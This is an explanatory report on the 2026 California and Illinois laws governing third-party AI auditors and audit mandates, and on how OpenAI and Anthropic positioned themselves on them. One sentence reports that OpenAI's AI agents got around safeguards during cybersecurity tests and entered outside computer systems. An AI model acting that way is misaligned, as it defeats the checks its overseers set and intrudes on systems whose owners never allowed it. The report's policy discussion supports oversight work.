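# OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for California's 2026 laws on third-party AI auditors

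## What a third-party AI audit is, and what happened in September 2026

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set rules for the outside organizations that audit artificial intelligence systems. Anthropic had endorsed both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day of the signing. On September 15, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, spoke at a roundtable with lawmakers in Washington. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, he supported the parts of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits, the first time OpenAI had backed such a federal mandate.

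OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic makes the Claude models. Both companies were preparing in September 2026 to sell shares to the public, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must publish accounts that an outside accountant has audited. The question of whether an outsider must also examine its AI models is much newer, and the law on it was changing quickly in 2026.

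### From financial audits to AI audits

In a third-party AI audit, an outside organization examines an AI company or its models, and people who cannot do so themselves can use its findings. OpenAI tends to call this "independent assessment" and Anthropic "independent evaluation". The arrangement is modeled on the financial audit, in which a company pays an accounting firm to check its accounts against agreed accounting rules and sign an opinion on whether they give a fair picture. Investors and lenders, who cannot go through the books themselves, rely on that opinion.

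Outsiders have examined algorithms for decades, often after somebody complained. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a staff analysis for a July hearing, recounts some early cases. American Airlines began using a booking program in the 1960s and extended it to other airlines in the 1980s. An audit then found that the program put American's own flights at the top of every search, even when they were longer or cost more. The airline's president told Congress that this preference was "the competitive raison d'etre for having created the system". In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial program for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, rated Black defendants as more likely to reoffend than white ones, even after the journalists controlled for prior crimes, age and gender. In 2020 Twitter users noticed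 that the site's image-cropping tool favored white faces over Black ones, and Twitter later confirmed it.

In all three cases people could see what was wrong by comparing the program's outputs with what a fair program would have produced. Large language models are harder to judge because they do thousands of different things, the companies keep most of the design secret, and the dangers that worry legislators most may not show up in ordinary use. An outsider can learn something from the public product, but for the rest the company has to give the auditor access. Pressure on companies to give this access grew during the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had got around safeguards during cybersecurity tests and entered outside computer systems, and MLex (2026) reported that policymakers increasingly did not want companies to evaluate themselves.

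### Compliance audits and technical assessments

The evidence an auditor needs depends on the purpose of the audit. A compliance audit checks whether a company follows the law or its own published safety rules. The clearest example is in Illinois, where Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law applies to large frontier developers. Frontier developers train the most capable AI models, and laws usually define them by the computing power used in training and often by revenue as well. Illinois sets the revenue threshold at $500 million a year. Companies covered by the law must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks. They must also hire an outside auditor every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

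The Illinois auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviation and the company's reasons for it, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior people are in charge and have real authority. To do this, the auditor reads test records, policies and sign-offs, and talks to the people who produced them. Illinois gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, was more specific and listed unredacted materials, personnel and records.

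A technical assessment is an outside test of what a model can do, how it behaves and what risks it poses. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that the law require such assessments. A qualified third party would test the most powerful models for their level of risk in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The auditor needs access to the model itself for these tests. For example, testing whether a model can break into a computer network requires giving it that task and watching what it does, and the company's account of its own tests is a poor substitute. Anthropic's proposal would therefore give the auditor access to the developer's most capable models, even if they are not on sale.

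Suppose a company has promised to test every new model before release for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A compliance auditor would ask for the dated results and the name of the person who approved the release. A technical assessor would test the model itself. The two could well reach opposite verdicts on the same company, because a developer can keep every promise in a weak framework and still release a dangerous model, or neglect its paperwork and release a harmless one. The two jobs overlap somewhat, though. Anthropic's evaluator would also read the company's unredacted risk report and publish a review of it, which is closer to what a compliance auditor does.

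### What decides an audit's worth

The California committee's staff wrote that outside evaluation can reveal hidden risks only if auditors have expertise, independence, access and standards. Access depends mostly on the kind of audit. AI auditing differs most from accounting in the other three, and most of the argument over legislation has been about them.

AI auditing mostly lacks the examinations, licenses and disciplinary boards that accounting has. The people best able to test frontier models also tend to work for the companies that build them, as an article in Fortune (2026) pointed out. In a letter opposing AB 1405, four business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". They had a motive to put it that strongly, since a lack of auditors is an argument against requiring audits. Their complaint probably applies more to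 technical assessments than to compliance audits. An experienced accountant could learn to check whether a company followed its written procedures, but judging whether a model gives real help to a bioweapons program takes a biologist who knows how to get the most out of the model.

Even a competent auditor may not be independent if the company it audits chooses and pays it, because an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. In June, Anthropic suggested government funding, or a pool of money from several sources, so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer. California's legislators kept the usual arrangement, in which the company pays. An auditor designated by the state under SB 813 may charge the company market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This prevents a company from paying for a favorable result, but the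 auditor may still be lenient in the hope of repeat business. An auditor's staff can also compromise an audit if they hope to work for the company or have recently left it.

An audit also depends on the standard the auditor measures the company against. Accountants have a long and detailed body of rules. In a compliance audit of an AI company, the auditor instead uses the law or the company's own framework, and a company that writes its own framework has some say in how strict the audit will be. For technical assessments, there is often no agreement on which tests reveal a danger or how much danger is too much. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that the third-party audits in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law rely on methodologies that nobody has yet developed. Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told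 CIO Dive that safety audits are most effective when there is a standard or a defined set of expectations. AB 1405 seems to allow for this gap, since it requires auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

### Audit mandates and rules for auditors

Whether a company must be audited at all is a separate question. A law that requires companies to be audited is an audit mandate, while other laws only set who may audit and how. Accounting has both kinds of law, though either could exist without the other. Securities law requires listed companies to publish audited accounts, and in California a state board licenses the accountants.

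SB 813 and AB 1405 set rules for auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate organizations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law will have to register with the same agency from 2029. Neither law requires OpenAI, Anthropic or any other developer to hire one of these auditors. The enacted text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that nothing in the new chapter of state law requires a company to engage a designated organization, or to undergo an audit, as a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system in California. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, described it as a voluntary framework in a press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has no such disclaimer,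 but its duties fall on the auditors and on the agency that keeps the register.

Some press coverage wrongly described the California laws as requiring audits. CBS News' Sacramento station used the headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, and StateScoop's otherwise careful report mentioned California's "new audit requirements". MLex correctly contrasted the two laws with the Illinois one, which does require audits.

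California now has only one audit mandate, which covers child safety on companion chatbots. Newsom signed it, SB 1119, on September 10, the day after he signed the two auditor bills. It requires chatbot operators to submit to independent audits of their compliance with the state's rules on chatbots and children, according to the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. The audits do not cover the catastrophic risks at issue in Illinois and in Congress. A Massachusetts Senate proposal would mandate technical assessments of those risks, requiring big developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess their models, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

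OpenAI and Anthropic accepted no duty to be audited by endorsing SB 813 and AB 1405, whereas endorsing a mandate would have meant asking the state to impose one. They may still have expected such a duty to follow. The committee's staff took the business groups' letter as a sign that the main obstacle to audit mandates in California had been the lack of rules on who may audit and to what standard. If that is right, the 2026 laws remove the obstacle. But this reading takes the opponents' stated reasons at face value, and they could raise new objections. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that the laws were a first step toward future requirements and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Both companies had also supported the Illinois mandate, so their support is not limited to laws that impose no duties on them.

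### What SB 53 already required

When the two bills passed, California already regulated both companies under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom had signed in September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) reported that the law covers developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power and imposes more requirements on those with gross annual revenues above $500 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both have revenues well above that amount.

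A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company deals with catastrophic risks and how it takes account of national and international standards and industry best practices. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law protects employees who disclose significant health and safety risks, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that break it, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025).

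SB 53 set many requirements that a compliance auditor could check, above all that a company do what its framework promises, but it did not provide for such an auditor. The attorney general could act on a violation but would first have to learn of it, for example from an incident report or an employee. When Newsom signed the law, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called it a step forward but said its penalties were relatively weak. He also wanted technically robust third-party evaluations (Fortune, 2025). An earlier version of the bill had gone part of the way by including a yearly outside audit of each large developer's compliance with its own safety rules, but the version Newsom signed left it out.

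## 2024 to July 2026: audit mandates fail in California and pass in Illinois

Before SB 53 lost its yearly audit requirement in 2025, a similar requirement had already failed in California. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had included it in SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic gave it hesitant support.

### SB 1047 and the letters of August 2024

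SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models write a safety and security protocol before training, build in a way to shut a model down, and assess its risks before releasing it. An outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and set up a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July staff analysis of the successor bill.

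SB 1047's compliance audits would have covered every requirement of the bill, including the requirement that developers take "reasonable care" to avoid harm. That requirement would have been unusually hard to audit. Courts usually decide whether someone took reasonable care, and they do so after an accident, when they can reason from an actual injury. The auditor would have had to judge it every year, even though nothing would have gone wrong in most years.

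Anthropic had by then published its own view of outside testing, in an essay from March 2024. *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* predicted that "ultimately some form of third-party testing will be a legal requirement" for putting AI models into wide use. It did not ask for that requirement. Anthropic thought it was not yet obvious what standards a model should have to meet, and that "the way to learn that is to prototype such a regime". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the passage in 2026 and contrasted it with Anthropic's later call for binding rules. The essay was about technical assessment of models, so it did not establish how Anthropic would view a bill proposing compliance audits.

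Both companies put their views of SB 1047 in writing on August 21, 2024. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because their dangers, such as biological and nuclear weapons, were matters of national security. He said federal agencies had the expertise, and that states competing with them for the few qualified people would "dilute the already limited expertise across agencies". He also warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He was content to leave issues such as hiring bias, deepfakes and data center construction to the states.

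Kwon did not mention the audits. Wiener responded that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is slightly unfair, because Kwon objected to letting the attorney general and a board inside the Government Operations Agency enforce the safety protocols. But he objected because a state would be enforcing them, and he did not criticise how the bill told the state to do it. Kwon gave no indication in the letter of whether OpenAI would have accepted the same audit under a federal law. He said OpenAI supported federal efforts including a bill to give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to test advanced models.

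Legislators had adopted many of the amendments Anthropic requested some weeks earlier and left out many others. In a letter to Newsom, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that he now believed the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though the company was "not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). He thought companies like his could bear the burden of complying. He particularly valued the rule that developers be honest about their safety protocols, because nothing at the time prevented a company from misleading the public about its own.

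His first remaining concern was auditing. Anthropic had objected to an earlier version of the bill that let a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, issue prescriptive guidance and let the state act against a developer before any harm had occurred. The amendments removed the division but moved some of its powers to the Government Operations Agency, which could issue binding requirements for private auditors. The agency's guidance to developers on their safety protocols was still optional.

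Amodei worried about how these powers would work together. A developer could ignore the agency's guidance and reject an auditor's recommendations, but it could not refuse the audit. An auditor working under the agency's rules would judge whether the developer had taken reasonable care, so optional advice could become a condition of passing. Amodei did not explain the mechanism in that much detail. As best he understood it, the arrangement would not lead to unnecessary enforcement, but he found the wording ambiguous enough to raise with the governor.

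He did not object to auditors themselves. He wrote that the provision could lead to "a well-functioning audit ecosystem" if the state carried it out well, but that the audits might not focus on the bill's core safety aspects if the state carried it out poorly. He also named third-party auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable while best practices were still changing, and thought a more prescriptive system might make sense in as little as two to three years. In June 2026, a little under two years later, he called for mandatory testing.

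SB 813 and AB 1405, which Anthropic endorsed in August 2026, also give a state agency powers over private auditors. But neither bill requires a developer to give an auditor access, a difference that may have mattered. Without that requirement, the agency's rules for auditors have much less force against a company that dislikes them.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he insisted on a solution "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He objected to the bill as a whole and left open whether to require audits. He then convened a working group of academics and other experts. Its final report, in June 2025, recommended among other things that the state use third-party assessments.

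### The audit clause in SB 53

SB 53 was Wiener's attempt to turn the working group's report into law. The version that reached the Assembly's privacy committee in July 2025 had no audit requirement, and the committee added one. It was milder than the one in SB 1047. The auditor would have checked only whether a developer followed its own safety protocol, not whether it took reasonable care. The requirement would have started in 2030, to give what the committee's staff called "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The auditor would have had access to any materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and the results would have gone to the attorney general.

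While the clause was still in the bill, OpenAI asked Newsom for a way to avoid state requirements altogether. Lehane's (2025) letter of August 11, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, proposed that California treat a frontier developer as compliant with its rules if the developer signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice for AI models, or entered a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI would have qualified almost at once, since it had announced the week before that it intended to sign the European code and had already committed to working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation on evaluations of its models.

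Lehane did not mention SB 53 or audits, but if the state had accepted his proposal as he stated it, the exemption would presumably have covered the yearly audit along with the rest of the bill. The federal center tests models, and Lehane argued that such bodies could carry out reviews "that a state simply cannot do", since some of the tests require sensitive information and national security expertise. In effect, he was offering a federal technical assessment, under an agreement OpenAI had entered voluntarily, in place of a compliance audit required by California. The federal tests would not have shown California whether OpenAI was keeping its published promises.

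The audit clause lasted about six weeks. The Assembly Appropriations Committee removed it on August 29, according to *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a newsletter essay by nomadsvagabonds that criticizes OpenAI's letter. The amended text of September 5 no longer contained it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a second staff analysis written for a September 11 hearing, listed the cut first among many changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless the legislature amended it. The staff did not list OpenAI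 on either side.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, ten days after the committee vote and three days after the amended text. By then, the bill no longer required audits. Anthropic (2025) praised the bill for applying the working group's principle of "trust but verify" through disclosure, in contrast to "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". The audits would have provided most of the verification. The company did not ask California to restore them, but it did set out three other ways the state should build on the law. It wanted a better test of which models the law should cover, more detail from developers about their evaluations, and a power for regulators to update the rules.

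The dates show that in September 2025 Anthropic did not regard an audit mandate as a condition of its support, or even as one of the three improvements most worth mentioning. They do not prove that Anthropic wanted the clause removed or had been waiting for its removal. The same round of amendments changed a dozen other things, and a company may prefer to endorse a bill when the text is close to final. The bill also required fairly little change at Anthropic, which wrote that the requirements would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed.

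SB 53 still requires some disclosure about outside evaluation. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must summarize in its report on each new model how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could say so and comply. The July version would also have required developers to disclose how much access an outside assessor got before release, whether the assessor was independent, and what limits the developer had placed on what the assessor could publish. The final law doesn't require these disclosures, which readers need to judge whether an outside assessment was worth anything.

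Audit requirements in other California bills also failed. SB 243, on companion chatbots, became law in 2025 without the regular audits that an earlier version required. SB 503, on biased AI in health care, had lost its audit clause and was still waiting for an Assembly vote in July 2026. AB 1064, which would have restricted companion chatbots for children, also had an audit clause in an earlier version. Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. At the start of July 2026, the committee's staff wrote that California still had not enacted any audit requirement for AI systems.

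New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement for frontier developers in the RAISE Act, but the final law omitted it, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), written for Capitol News Illinois, instead reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to fall under the law. The law firms that analyzed the Illinois act agree with the NYU center. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the Illinois audit the first such requirement for large frontier developers.

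### What Illinois requires

Illinois passed the audit mandate that California had dropped. The legislature approved SB 315 in May 2026, with no votes against it in the House (110 to 0) and five in the Senate, and Governor Pritzker signed it on July 6. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as versions of one template, to which Illinois added the audit and several smaller features.

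Developers above the $500 million revenue threshold must be audited every year if they have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The duty to publish a safety framework starts on the same date. Most of the rest of the law takes effect a year earlier, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The first audits will come two years earlier than the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required.

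The Senate-passed version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who know about frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the audit's result.

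The auditor's access includes unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act, but the developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, restrict note-taking, and forbid copying. These limits can protect any trade secrets or details useful to an attacker in the developer's files. They could also slow the audit and make its conclusions harder to support, because an auditor who cannot keep copies has less evidence if the developer disputes a finding.

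At the end of the audit, the auditor writes a report with findings on compliance, deviations and internal controls. The report must also explain the method, describe the information the auditor reviewed, name the people who took part and disclose their conflicts of interest. It may recommend improvements, and the lead auditor signs it. These details tell outsiders something about how thorough the audit was, which matters because the field has no established firms whose reputations they could rely on.

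Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer chooses what to redact as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The state can ask for access to the report, but the same redactions apply, so ordinarily only the auditor and the company see the whole document. The company must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is in use and five years after that. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have sent audit results to the attorney general. Illinois also requires publication, so journalists, researchers and rival companies can read the findings.

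A developer that fails to hire an auditor faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The first penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for OpenAI and Anthropic. The audit probably matters more as a source of evidence. A developer's failure to follow its own framework is a separate violation, and each year the Illinois attorney general will receive a signed account of any material deviation, which California's attorney general does not get under SB 53.

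California and Illinois require nearly the same framework, so the Illinois auditor will probably check much the same document that OpenAI and Anthropic already publish for California. Californians will be able to read the audit results.

Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, helped shape the bill but told Dougherty that a company could pass a compliance audit "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". He wanted mandatory technical assessments, in which outside evaluators would examine the risks of the models themselves and judge whether they were ready for release.

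### How the two companies came to support it

Anthropic supported the Illinois bill without reservation. When the legislature passed it, Cesar Fernandez, the company's head of state and local government relations, said that "this kind of enforceable accountability matters more than ever", according to the Daily Herald. He hoped that other states and the federal government would build on it. Anthropic also sent representatives to the signing. This was a change from its 2024 letter, in which the company worried that mandatory audits might become a means of enforcement before any harm had occurred. Differences between the bills explain part of the change. The Illinois auditor does not have to decide whether a developer took reasonable care, and no state agency writes the auditor's instructions.

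As late as the spring of 2026, OpenAI was backing a very different bill in the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). It would have shielded a developer from liability for critical harms that its model caused, as long as the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could meet the publication requirement by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety rules or by entering a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Lehane had asked California for almost the same two options in August 2025. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified for the bill and warned against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*.

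Niedermeyer also told an Illinois Senate committee in April that the federal government was still well placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could pass aligned laws and so "help create a de facto national direction of travel". This was an early statement of the strategy OpenAI calls reverse federalism. The strategy removed the main objection in Kwon's 2024 letter, at least for states willing to copy one another's laws. OpenAI also supported SB 315 as it moved through the legislature, as Dougherty reported.

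SB 315 gives developers another way to comply, though a narrower one than OpenAI had wanted. A company may satisfy the Illinois law by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated. The state may designate one only if its incident-reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois and it requires independent third-party audits about as strict as the state's. Signing the European code or a voluntary testing agreement with a federal agency would not be enough.

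After the signing, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, listed "independent, objective audits" as one of three core elements that state laws on frontier AI should share. Only Illinois required a yearly audit, though Lehane wrote as if California, New York and Illinois had already aligned on all three elements, so his list was partly a recommendation that other states adopt one. He also argued that states should leave "highly technical reviews" to federal experts with access to classified systems. Kwon had made much the same point about expertise in 2024. OpenAI now accepted that a state may require an outsider to check whether the company keeps its promises, but it still held that the federal government should handle the testing of dangerous capabilities.

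Much of the industry did not follow the two companies. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told a committee in May that the bill would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. That criticism would have applied more strongly to SB 1047, which used a test of reasonable care, than to a law under which auditors mainly check whether a company did what it had written down. But Linero was right about the lack of standards. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and hardly any exist for frontier AI.

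The Illinois audit duty that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed would not bind them until 2028, and it let them choose their own auditor and write their own framework. It was still stronger than anything California was about to require of frontier developers, since SB 813 and AB 1405 do not oblige them to hire an auditor. California's rules will not bind auditors working under Illinois law, but the Illinois duty gave both companies a practical interest in bills like California's, which could affect whether qualified auditors exist by 2028 and whose standards they use.

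## February 2025 to September 2026: how the two California bills were written and what they require

State senator Jerry McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan both introduced their bills on February 21, 2025. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 dealt with AI auditors from the start. McNerney's SB 813 originally would have required occupational therapists to keep client records for ten years instead of seven. A month later, McNerney replaced the whole text with a plan for private organizations to certify AI models, and he rewrote the bill heavily three more times before Governor Newsom signed it. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored SB 813, which in California means it promoted the bill from outside the legislature.

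### 2025: certificates that would have protected developers in court

Under the March 2025 draft of SB 813, reproduced by CalMatters, California's attorney general would have designated private bodies as multistakeholder regulatory organizations for three years at a time. An applicant had to submit a plan explaining how it would audit models and deal with risks such as cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons, and models acting autonomously. The attorney general could accept or reject the plan but not change it. A designated body could then certify a model whose developer had exercised "heightened care" and followed best practices, and it had to withdraw the certificate if the model stopped meeting its requirements.

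Developers had a strong reason to want a certificate, because it would have given them an affirmative defense against lawsuits over injury or property damage caused by a certified model. A developer could have defeated such a claim by proving that the model was certified when the harm happened, even if the plaintiff could show that the developer had been careless.

McNerney weakened this protection in May 2025, so that a certificate would only have created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care. The court would have assumed reasonable care unless the injured person produced enough evidence to the contrary. It is hard to say how much this would have helped developers, because people who sue for negligence normally have to prove a lack of care anyway. But a jury that had to presume care from a state-approved certificate would probably have wanted stronger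 evidence against the developer.

In both versions, companies would have paid private organizations for valuable certificates, and a lenient certifier could have expected more customers. The attorney general could revoke a certifier's designation after a model it had certified caused significant harm. The May draft also required the attorney general to write rules on certifiers' conflicts of interest.

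The Senate's judiciary committee voted 10–0 in April 2025 to approve SB 813. The appropriations committee then held the bill on May 23, which stopped it for the rest of the year, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

### January to July 2026: a state commission and two tiers of standards

McNerney revived SB 813 in January 2026 without the presumption. The certifiers were now called independent verification organizations (IVOs), and a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission, rather than the attorney general, would designate them. Its eight members could not work for an AI developer or own shares in one except through a fund. IVOs would still certify models, and would also report to the legislature every year on models' capabilities, the risks they had observed and the results of their certification assessments. The Senate passed this version 31–7 on January 27.

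In June, McNerney changed the commission's job to writing two tiers of standards for auditors to apply. The minimum compliance standards would set out how to judge whether an AI system met the requirements of California law, and the advanced safety standards how to judge whether it "substantially exceeds" those requirements and reflects emerging best practices. Ordinary auditors would use the minimum standards. IVOs, which the staff of the Assembly's privacy committee called "effectively super-auditors", would specialize in the advanced ones.

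The June draft also changed who would sit on the commission, which now had seven members. Two seats were for representatives of businesses that develop or deploy AI, one with more than 100 workers and one with fewer. The January draft had barred AI companies' employees from membership. The other seats went to an academic, a representative of civil society, a representative of workers, the president of the state accountancy board and the attorney general.

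By then McNerney and Bauer-Kahan had announced that they were working together. His commission would write voluntary standards, and her register would list the auditors who applied them. SB 813 would take effect only if AB 1405 also became law. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that a standing commission could keep standards up to date as a statute could not, and that the advanced tier would give careful developers a credible way to prove they had done more than the minimum. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the committee's list of supporters and opponents for the July 1 hearing.

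The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless McNerney amended it. It doubted that seven people could have the expertise to judge audit methods in fields as different as health care, finance and transportation, and pointed out that established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists over many years. It also asked what legal force the standards would have. If companies had to treat them as binding in practice, it argued, the commission would be making regulations without the notice, public comment and judicial review that California requires of its agencies.

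TechNet, the coalition of technology executives that had also opposed the Illinois audit mandate, objected to the bill outright. AI companies sell the same product everywhere, and TechNet feared California's definition of "substantially exceeds" would conflict with other states' definitions. Ohio was considering its own IVO bill, and Connecticut was considering a pilot program. TechNet also thought California might end up with two inconsistent audit systems, because the legislature was negotiating audits of companion chatbots in separate bills.

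The committee's amendments in July partly addressed this. The commission would have to align its work with existing audit standards where practicable, and accept audits that a company had already undergone to meet similar requirements. Its criteria would have to be "objective and clearly defined". The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each appoint one member, as the advocacy group Encode had asked, and a practicing accountant would replace the accountancy board's president on the commission. But the bill would still create a seven-member commission to write standards. The staff suggested that McNerney could meet the Chamber's objections by building the commission more fully into an existing agency, having expert working groups develop individual standards, and sending their recommendations through the ordinary rulemaking process.

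### August 2026: the commission disappears

On August 24, six days before the final votes, McNerney deleted the commission, both tiers of standards and the power to write any standards. That left a process for the state's existing Government Operations Agency to designate IVOs. The bill kept the working groups required by the June draft and added rules on who must sit on them. The same amendments required yearly reports from IVOs and specified that no company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit.

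The amendments removed most of what the Chamber and TechNet had objected to. No seven-member body would have to understand every industry, and California would not have its own definition of "substantially exceeds" that other states could contradict. The amendments did less to address the Chamber's objections about procedure. SB 813 does not specify whether the agency must follow the state's rulemaking procedure when it sets its criteria for IVOs. The timing of the amendments alone does not establish that the trade associations caused them. Cost or the governor's wishes could also have played a part.

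A second set of amendments, on August 26, changed the definition of independence. Two days earlier, the bill had defined an IVO as an auditor with no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assesses. An auditor that took most of its income from one developer might well have failed that test. The new wording dropped "financial" and added that an IVO may accept payment at market rates as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must still consider whether financial relationships affect an IVO's judgment, so it could reject an auditor that depends on a single client for its income, but the law does not require it to.

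Some descriptions of the law do not reflect these changes. GovBuddy, a bill-tracking site, prints the final text below a summary in which the commission still designates IVOs and charges them fees, though the final law has no commission. The summary is marked as verified on September 15, 2026, six days after Newsom signed the law.

### What SB 813 requires

The law, which became sections 8898 to 8898.4 of the Government Code, mostly consists of instructions to the Government Operations Agency. By January 1, 2028, the agency must decide what applicants must submit, what standards an auditor must meet to become an IVO, and how an IVO can lose its designation. The law sets no deadline for designating the first IVO, so there may be none for some time after January 2028.

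An applicant must show its qualifications and describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The January version of the bill would also have required applicants to define an acceptable level of risk and set numerical targets for it. The final law dropped this requirement, so two IVOs could assess the same model by different methods and disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

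In setting its criteria, the agency must consider at least four things about an auditor:

- whether it can assess the risks of an AI system and identify the metrics and methods behind its assessment
- whether it has people with enough technical expertise
- whether it identifies and manages conflicts of interest, which is where the payment rule comes in
- whether it is free of the assessed company's control when it reaches its conclusions

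These criteria apply to AI systems "in operation". The phrase may simply mean working systems, but it fits a model already on the market better than one awaiting release. A developer deciding whether a new model is safe to release needs the assessment beforehand. The agency could clarify what the phrase means when it writes its criteria.

The agency must also have a procedure for suspending or removing an IVO. It must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, false statements in applications or audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and any conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. Cybersecurity matters because an assessor of frontier models may hold information useful to an attacker. Losing the designation is the only penalty the law provides for IVOs.

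Before it settles its procedures and criteria, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must report the groups' findings to the legislature. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore have a say in how the state chooses the organizations that may later assess their models. Requiring engineers from competing companies makes it harder for one company to shape the criteria in its favor, but it does little to counter interests that all developers share, such as keeping assessments cheap.

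Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarizes the IVO's standards and methods and describes any changes in its governance, funding or application. It does not have to include anything about the models the IVO has assessed, so legislators will see assessment results only if the IVO or its client chooses to publish them. The January draft would have given legislators combined results from all of an IVO's assessments.

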